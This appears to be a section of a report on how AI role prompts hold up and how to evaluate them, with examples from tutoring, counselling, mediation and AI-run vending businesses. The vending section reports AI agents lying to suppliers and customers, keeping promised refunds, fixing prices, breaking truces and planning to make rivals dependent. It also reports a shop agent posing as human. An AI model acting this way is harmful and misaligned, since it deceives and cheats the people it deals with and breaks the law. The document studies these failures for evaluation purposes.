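The content of the conversation matters as well as its length. In one example, Gemma 3 began two conversations in keeping with its persona. It still expressed the persona after the one directed at the persona, but not after the one devoted to a task. This is a concern for tutor and adviser roles, where conversations are mostly about the task.

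The result can also depend on who does the rating. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits. They measured how the models described themselves and how observers rated the models' writing. These measures can differ because a model that has stopped acting in its role can still repeat the role description in its prompt. We would therefore learn very little from asking a model whether it is still acting as a tutor.

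*RoleBreak* (2026), a test for spoken conversation, applies pressure aimed at a role in a particular context during long dialogues, one of which runs to 35 turns. It scores the replies against detailed criteria, including which emotions would suit the moment. The paper cites earlier findings that personas, instruction-following and safety can all deteriorate as a conversation grows, but those studies didn't test whether a role holds under this kind of pressure.

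Many drift studies measure a model's personality rather than how well it does a job. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, for instance, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues gave two models traits such as openness and had them talk to each other. An AI tutor could pass a personality test by staying warm and patient for a hundred messages, even if it gradually began to hand out solutions.

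There is also some evidence that a model can become less reliable at its duties in a long conversation. In Ting and colleagues' counselling experiments, DeepSeek-V3 became much less likely to follow instructions to give direction as the conversation grew longer. Length may also matter because it gives the user more chances to write something that shifts the model, as users' messages did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

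#### Roles that hold only under some conditions

A model can also keep to its role in some situations and not in others. *When Roles Fail* (2026) gives an example from political analysis, where models had to act as charitable advocates for politicians' statements. Mistral Large kept to this role about as often with English statements (67% of runs) as with German ones (68%).

The quality of the statement mattered far more. For statements scored −1 on "logos" (appeal to reason), Mistral stayed charitable in only 31% of the English runs and 17% of the German ones. No other model tested kept the role to any meaningful degree for such statements.

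The paper's measures of drift include one index of how far a model departs from its role and another of the direction. For the English statements, these averaged 0.444 and −0.444, so all the departures went the same way. "Drift" here means that a run ended outside the role, not that the model moved away from it over many turns.

The overall figure of 67% would mislead someone who used the model mainly on weak statements. But the model may have been more honest when it failed to be charitable. The subtitle refers to "epistemic constraints", and a model that can't find a good case for a badly supported claim is failing as an advocate, though perhaps not as an analyst. Whether we should want the model to stay in the role depends on what we are using the advocate for.

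### When the model adapts to the user

Models also change their manner to match the person they are talking to. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), researchers gave models the first five turns of a dialogue between two people and had them continue as one of the speakers. The models adapted their language to the conversation, by most measures in a pattern similar to people's. They also distinguished between the speaker they were replacing and the one they were addressing. But they shared many more proper nouns with the previous message than people did.

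A small informal experiment in 2026 tested how models respond when the conversation conflicts with their instructions, by giving them a system prompt that was wrong about the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro was told that it was helping young children, but the messages it received were about an adult's financial plans. In its written reasoning, it identified the user as an adult but decided to keep explaining everything in a child's terms. In another conversation, where the prompt wrongly described the user's expertise, it decided that it could drop the prescribed manner.

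Llama-3.3-70B showed little sign of adapting. Only seven conversations with DeepSeek finished, and the models that wrote and judged the conversations often confused a hint about the user with an explicit request. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt or fail to adapt, but not how often each happens.

Some adaptation is part of doing the job well. A counsellor who speaks to a retired judge as she would to a frightened teenager is doing her job badly. DeepSeek's instruction to use simple words was based on a mistake, and the adult with financial plans would have been better served if DeepSeek had ignored it.

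A model can change how it pursues the role's purpose and stay in the role, but not if it changes the purpose itself. A tutor who gives a tired student shorter explanations has adapted, but one who finishes the homework because the student is tired has given up the role. The tutor specification in *RoleFUZZER* required the tutor to adapt to the student and also to withhold solutions. The models were much better at adapting than at withholding solutions.

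A score that measures only consistency would penalise good adaptation as well as bad. The model that kept speaking to an adult as if to a child would score well.

### A goal to maximise

Businesses often combine a role with a goal, such as increasing sales. The goal gives a clear measure of success, but the role's limits, such as treating customers honestly, may be missing from the prompt.

#### A real shop

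In Project Vend, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop sold real products to real customers, mostly Anthropic employees. Willison quotes part of the system prompt in the blog post *Project Vend*. The prompt told the model that it owned a vending machine and said, "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". It also warned that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

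The prompt contained little about how to treat customers, and the model treated them generously. It handed out discount codes, gave some items away and sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. After a customer pointed out that almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it offered them again within days.

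Other choices were sensible. The model found suppliers for unusual products, acted on a suggestion to take pre-orders, and refused requests for harmful items. But it also gave customers details for a payment account that didn't exist, and for about a day it wrote as though it were a human shopkeeper. The shop lost money overall. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests.

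Anthropic's second-phase report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran real machines in San Francisco, New York and London, with better tools and revised instructions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products.

The researchers also added a second agent as chief executive to put pressure on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

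The agents also overlooked legal limits on their roles. Both were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A model can't infer which deals are illegal from the goal of making a profit, and a human manager would also have to know or find out.

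#### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, uses simulated customers. According to Epoch AI, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines and can write to one another.

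Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,017. Andon Labs' list of what the model did along the way, quoted in Inc., includes fixing prices, lying to suppliers about buying only from them, exploiting a rival's desperate position and lying to customers about refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money on the grounds that "every dollar matters".

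Later models did not all behave this way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less than earlier models, and that Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which invented a cheaper offer from a competing distributor. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs.

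Claude Opus 5 went further in some respects. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it made up quotes from competitors, paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, and broke 11 truces with rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

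#### What the instruction asked for and what the model added

Andon Labs summarises the goal as "maximize money balance over time". This invites hard bargaining and discourages refunds, and a score based only on the final balance gives a model no credit for honesty. But an honest owner could pursue each aim without cheating anyone, and the middle column of the table gives examples.

| Aim that follows from the goal | An honest way to pursue it | What some models did |
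|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers less | Collect real quotes and bargain | Invented quotes or claimed to buy from only one supplier |
| Spend less on refunds | Remove expired stock and check each claim | Promised a refund and then kept the money |
| Avoid a price war | Sell different products | Agreed prices with rivals, then sometimes broke the agreement |
| Profit from selling to rivals | Offer a fair wholesale price | Planned to make a rival dependent and dictate its prices |

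Opus 4.8 had the same goal and apparently deceived nobody, which suggests that the goal alone didn't cause the misconduct. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a similar claim from Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

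It is also unclear how much money the models gained by being dishonest. Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors, but it differed from them in other ways. Opus 5 made the most money when it ran a business alone, averaging about $11,182. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400, despite breaking far more truces.

The model running the real shop was too generous, while the one running the simulated shop wasn't honest enough. The models were from different generations, so the setting may not explain the difference. The real shopkeeper also dealt with colleagues who chatted, joked and pleaded for discounts, whereas a simulated customer who never gets a refund can't complain to a regulator or tell friends. A model that treats simulated customers badly might not treat real ones that way, but a company could hardly rely on that.

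A model can recognise a limit and still break it, so adding the missing limits to the prompt may not be enough. In one simulation, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. It later proposed that the competitors divide the products among themselves or set minimum prices.

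## How can useful behaviour be told from behaviour that only looks right?

A company that wants to know whether its role prompt works will probably start by reading some conversations, or by asking other people or another model to rate them. These checks take little effort and can catch a model that is rude or goes off topic. But the ratings are based only on the text, which can look right for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps anyone.

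### What readers can judge

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, *PLOS Mental Health*, 2025) compared ChatGPT's replies to couples with those of therapists. Thirteen professionals, most of them clinical psychologists, and ChatGPT 4.0 replied to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. The therapists voted for the best human reply to each scene, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's. For each scene, 830 members of the US public saw one of the two replies at random. They guessed who had written it and rated it on five statements, such as whether it was caring and understanding.

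The readers correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, little better than chance. On a scale from 5 to 35, they rated ChatGPT's replies 27.7 on average and the therapists' 26.1. The ratings differed more by who the readers thought had written a reply than by who had actually written it.

| Actual author | Average rating if the reader guessed "therapist" | Average rating if the reader guessed "ChatGPT" |
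|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

A professional label seems to raise empathy ratings by itself. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, researchers told readers whether a physician or a chatbot had answered a set of medical questions, sometimes falsely. Readers found the most empathy in chatbot replies that they believed a physician had written. Because the researchers supplied the labels, this result is unlikely to come from readers assuming that a machine wrote the replies they disliked.

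These ratings show that ChatGPT can write replies that the public finds caring and suitable for therapy, but not whether the replies would have helped, because no couple received them. They are also weak evidence about short role prompts, because ChatGPT's prompt was more than 300 words long and described most of the qualities that readers would later rate. Its replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists'. On a separate, automatic measure of empathy, ChatGPT's lead was no longer reliable once Hatch and colleagues accounted for length and parts of speech, although that analysis included only 36 replies.

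#### Where clinicians notice more

Readers without clinical training can also miss differences that matter to clinicians. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested two very short role prompts on GPT-5.6. One began "You are a licensed therapist to the client who wrote the following message", and the other cast the model as a close friend. The model answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once in each role and once with no role.

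The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's view of who or what is to blame). Both roles soothed more than the default. The therapist also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend did the opposite. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister wrote that her sister ruins parties on purpose, the friend would be more likely than the therapist to agree.

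This is good evidence that one line can change the substance of a reply as well as its tone. But lay readers found the roles about equally helpful. When two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the user's view, most of the lay readers noticed in only 60% of cases. A service that chose between these prompts by user ratings would see almost no difference between them. The study covered only the model's first reply, and it didn't measure whether endorsement did any harm.

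*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* found a similar disagreement between patients and physicians over answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients thought ChatGPT's were slightly more accurate.

Experts sometimes prefer a model's reply to a human's. In *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026), 11 psychotherapists compared GPT-5.2's replies with what therapists had said in real sessions, and the model's replies scored higher on every quality they rated. However, the psychotherapists saw only isolated replies, a format that often favours AI, and a system supplied the model with passages from the literature on therapy.

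Other experts have been more critical. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), a clinical psychologist gave 100 AI replies an average of 5.00 for factual accuracy but only 1.82 for emotional attunement. The clinicians in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) reviewed how models handled a breakdown in the relationship between client and therapist. They often found the right elements, such as validation and a next step, but felt the models delivered them too quickly or too generally. Sometimes one clinician approved of a strategy that another found inadequate.

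### What model judges reward

Expert time is expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) tested such judges on the very short replies that counsellors use to keep a client talking, such as "I see" or "that sounds difficult". These made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in one set of face-to-face sessions and 4% to 5% in two sets of online sessions. They were almost absent from four collections of counselling dialogues written by language models.

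Qi picked 883 moments in Chinese, Japanese and English conversations where a human counsellor had replied in this way, and asked models to write the next reply. Two model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored the replies. The table gives their average scores for the Chinese conversations. The maximum quality score is 2.25, and a lower interruption score is better.

| Who replied | Quality (0 to 2.25) | Risk of interrupting the client (0 to 5) |
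|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked only for the next counsellor reply | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, told to reply minimally while the client is still talking | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellor | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The replies most likely to interrupt the client scored almost full marks for quality. A developer who used this score to improve a counselling prompt would get a model that talks too much.

The judges could see the problem, because the same two models gave the interruption scores. The results differed because the two scores asked them to judge different things. The quality score used an earlier study's marking scheme, which gives points for comprehensiveness, and a reply such as "I see" can earn few of those points.

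Without an instruction to reply minimally, GPT-5.4 never did so in the Chinese or Japanese conversations. When the prompt told it to, it did so 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese, which shows that it could use the technique. A short reply suited every moment in the test, so we don't know whether the instructed model would write more when a longer reply was needed.

Length affects other judgements as well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and model judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The model judges' ratings followed word count closely (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), while people's ratings followed it much less (0.44). People may have been judging whether the extra words were useful.

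Model judges did better in the study by Chi and colleagues, where two substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters. The judges marked whether each of nine defined behaviours was present, which may be easier than judging quality in general.

#### A "role fidelity" score

A precise question can still measure the wrong thing. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which therapists practise on a quarrelling couple played by language models. Alex, the "demander", criticises and presses for change, while Jordan, the "withdrawer", goes quiet or becomes defensive. To measure "role fidelity", the researchers gave GPT-4o a description of each character and asked whether each reply fitted it. GPT-4o could answer only yes, if the reply clearly reflected the role, or no, if it didn't reflect the role at all.

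GPT-4o answered yes for 70.7% of the replies in the full simulator and 4.9% of those in a simpler version. The simpler prompt gave each model only its name, its role as a member of a couple in therapy, and the couple's situation. It never mentioned demanding or withdrawing, so the 4.9% doesn't mean the models ignored their instructions.

This question measures surface match, because the judge compares a reply with a description of how the character talks. That is a sensible check on a simulated client, but it could mislead when applied to a counsellor. Psychologists who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues said that one reflection strengthened a client's belief that she was a burden, yet a judge could easily answer yes to that reflection.

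### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

We could also ask the model what technique it is using and why. It would probably give a fluent answer, but several studies have found that what models write about themselves is a poor guide to what they do.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested their behaviour. In one task, the researchers recorded whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when they presented it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, about what chance would produce.

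The researchers also told models to be agreeable, which is close to giving them a role. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently.

Personality tests written for people may not suit language models, so Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things models are known to do, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, but their answers still had almost no relation to how 151 people rated samples of the models' writing (an average correlation of 0.09). Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

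The models' self-descriptions on one trait, "responsiveness", matched the model judges' ratings (0.53) better than the human raters' (0.18). A company that checked a model's self-description only against a model judge could therefore find support that human raters wouldn't give.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine kinds of test, the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. This rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well (0.28). The models' answers therefore seem to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They also seem biased in the models' own favour, since the models predicted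 less harmful behaviour for themselves than for other AI agents.

None of these studies asked a model to explain a reply it had just written, a task where it could at least refer to the conversation. But a model playing a mediator would probably talk about neutrality whether or not it had been neutral, so its explanation may be just another part of the role.

### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

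Some tests depend less on whether the behaviour looks right. To illustrate them, suppose Ana can't sleep because her neighbour Tom practises the drums at night, and their town offers them a conversation with a model whose whole prompt is "You are a mediator between neighbours." A mediator helps both sides reach their own agreement and doesn't rule on who is right.

#### 1. Control prompts

The town should first run the same disputes with a minimal prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and with a mismatched one, such as "You are a wedding planner". If the minimal prompt does as well as the mediator prompt, the mediator role adds nothing. If the mismatched prompt improves on the minimal one by as much as the mediator prompt does, the improvement doesn't come from anything specific to mediation. Kassis's five prompts for science questions served the same purpose.

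A longer prompt that describes how to mediate is worth adding, though it may only replace one fault with another. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, experts thought a GPT model with a minimal prompt moved too quickly to solving the problem. With a more structured prompt, the model worked through a monotonous sequence.

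#### 2. A changed fact

The next step is to change one fact that should alter the model's technique and keep everything else the same. Suppose Ana now mentions that Tom has threatened her. A mediator should find out whether she is safe before inviting the two of them to negotiate. If the model still asks what a good outcome would look like for each of them, its question was not a response to this dispute, however thoughtful it seemed. Borchers and Shou's removal test for tutors used the same principle.

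Replies vary from run to run, so the town needs to run each version several times. It should also try a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the drums with a trumpet, to see how much the replies vary when nothing important has changed. This test can rule out a script that would suit any dispute.

#### 3. Coding by practitioners

Experienced mediators should then label the replies without knowing which prompt produced them. They may notice that a proposal came too early, or that a neutral-sounding summary favoured Tom. This can catch techniques that are used in the right proportions but at the wrong moments.

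At least two mediators should label each reply separately, since experts disagree, and the town should report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which expresses how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two mediators each call 90% of the replies appropriate. They would agree on 82% of replies by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, so the labels are much less reliable than the 85% suggests.

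An overall kappa can also hide differences between labels. When Wang and colleagues compared how their simulator and people labelled the stages of a session, the overall kappa was 0.77, but it was 1.00 for greetings and only 0.57 for the stage in which a partner raises a problem. A high kappa also shows only that raters apply the same standard, which could be a bad one.

#### 4. Plausible pressure

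Real neighbours will try to get the mediator to take their side. Ana may want it to agree that Tom is selfish, and Tom may want it to tell her that the law supports him. The town can write such conversations itself or search for them automatically, as *RoleFUZZER* does.

The simulated neighbours have to be difficult enough to show whether the mediator's good behaviour depends on their cooperation, since almost any mediator would look good with compliant neighbours. The experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* found the AI-simulated clients too compliant, because they showed little resistance and often accepted suggestions without qualification.

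#### 5. Outcomes after the conversation

The last test is whether the conversation helped the neighbours settle their dispute. Only this test can rule out a mediator that passes the first four but has no effect on disputes. The town could assign real disputes to the different prompts at random, then ask both neighbours six months later whether they have an agreement and are keeping it.

Tests that don't involve real neighbours are still worth doing first. They can catch a dangerous prompt before real neighbours use it. If few agreements last, they may also help to explain why, by showing whether the model ignored the facts of the dispute or gave in to the more insistent neighbour.

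### An invented trial of the mediator

Suppose the town randomly assigns 800 disputes to four prompts, 200 to each. A model judge classifies each reply by whether it clearly reflects a mediator's role. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Replies judged mediator-like | Agreements on the day (of 200) | Agreements kept after six months (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 38% | 84 | 58 |
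| "You are a wedding planner." | 21% | 82 | 56 |
| "You are a mediator between neighbours." | 86% | 118 | 60 |
| The mediator line plus 300 words on how to mediate | 94% | 116 | 61 |

The one-line prompt is a success by the first column of figures, because it more than doubles the share of mediator-like replies. The agreements reached on the day look like independent confirmation, since the mediator produced 34 more of them than the assistant did.

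Neighbours reached more agreements with the mediator's help than with the assistant's, but only two more lasted. They kept 51% of the agreements reached with the mediator (60 of 118) and 69% of those reached with the assistant (58 of 84). One possible reason for the mediator's lower rate is that the model had learned from written accounts of mediation that sessions end in agreement, and so hurried people towards one. Practitioners could read the conversations to check whether it did hurry them.

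The trial would be too small to rule out a lasting benefit from the mediator prompt. With 200 disputes per prompt, the difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The town would need about 1,350 disputes per prompt to have a good chance of detecting a real gain of five points. Some neighbours settle their quarrels on their own, so the town would also need a group that had no conversation to find out whether any of the four prompts helped.

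### What a clean record can show

Some failures are rare but serious, such as encouraging Ana to meet Tom alone after he has threatened her. Suppose that the town tests 300 conversations involving threats and finds no failure of this kind. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If the service handled 10,000 conversations like these, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures. The town would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

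It is easy to overestimate how independent test conversations are. Three hundred conversations might consist of ten invented disputes, each run 30 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the dispute, they provide little more information than ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they caught only 60%, as the lay readers did with endorsement, finding no failures in 300 conversations would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.7%.

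The limit applies only to cases like those tested. Three hundred clean conversations about noise set no limit for a dispute in which one neighbour has dementia, or for the next version of the model.

### Don't people judge professionals by appearance too?

People often choose a therapist or mediator after one short conversation, and few ask for evidence of results. It may seem unfair to require a randomised trial before trusting a model when we trust a human professional for a calm voice and good questions.

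But there are reasons to trust a licensed professional besides their manner. Supervisors watched them work and corrected them during their training. A licensing board can stop them from practising, and a client they harm may be able to sue. A role prompt can reproduce the manner without this training or accountability. The therapist prompt that Chi and colleagues tested included the word "licensed", although the model had no licence.

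This may help explain a result in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025). Both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists, but users still strongly preferred help from a person, and therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for more than general information. Someone can find an answer well written and still want advice from a person who is responsible for it.

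The objection has some force, since a licence doesn't guarantee good work, and many people who help others, like the peer counsellors Iftikhar and colleagues studied, don't have one. A fair trial of the town's mediator would include human mediators and count lasting agreements the same way for both. The town could also have a qualified mediator supervise the model and accept responsibility for its mistakes. The town, rather than the prompt, would then be providing some of the missing safeguards.

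### When looking right is enough

For some roles, the output only has to sound right. A novelist who asks a model to write as a menacing landlord needs a convincing letter, whether or not the eviction would hold up in court. Readers' opinions are then a direct measure of success.

Rehearsal comes close to this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 21 licensed therapists tried both versions of the simulated couple without knowing which was which. They rated the full version's overall realism at about 4.2 out of 5 and the simpler version's at 2.7. The simpler prompt was much like an ordinary role prompt, so a short prompt may not produce even the surface match that rehearsal needs.

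However, realism is useful in rehearsal only if it helps the trainee improve. The therapists expected the full version to be more effective for novices, but the study didn't measure anyone's skill afterwards. Trainees in *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026) found some of the AI client's replies generic and felt they couldn't build a real therapeutic relationship with it. A trainee who practises with a client that accepts every suggestion could also come to believe that first suggestions usually work.

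A system that also comments on the trainee's work has a second role, in which it must give useful advice as well as sound like a supervisor. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), several participants complained that the AI's suggested replies were unrealistically long for a live text conversation. A trainee who followed this advice could learn to interrupt clients who were still talking. Qi found a similar preference for longer replies in model judges.
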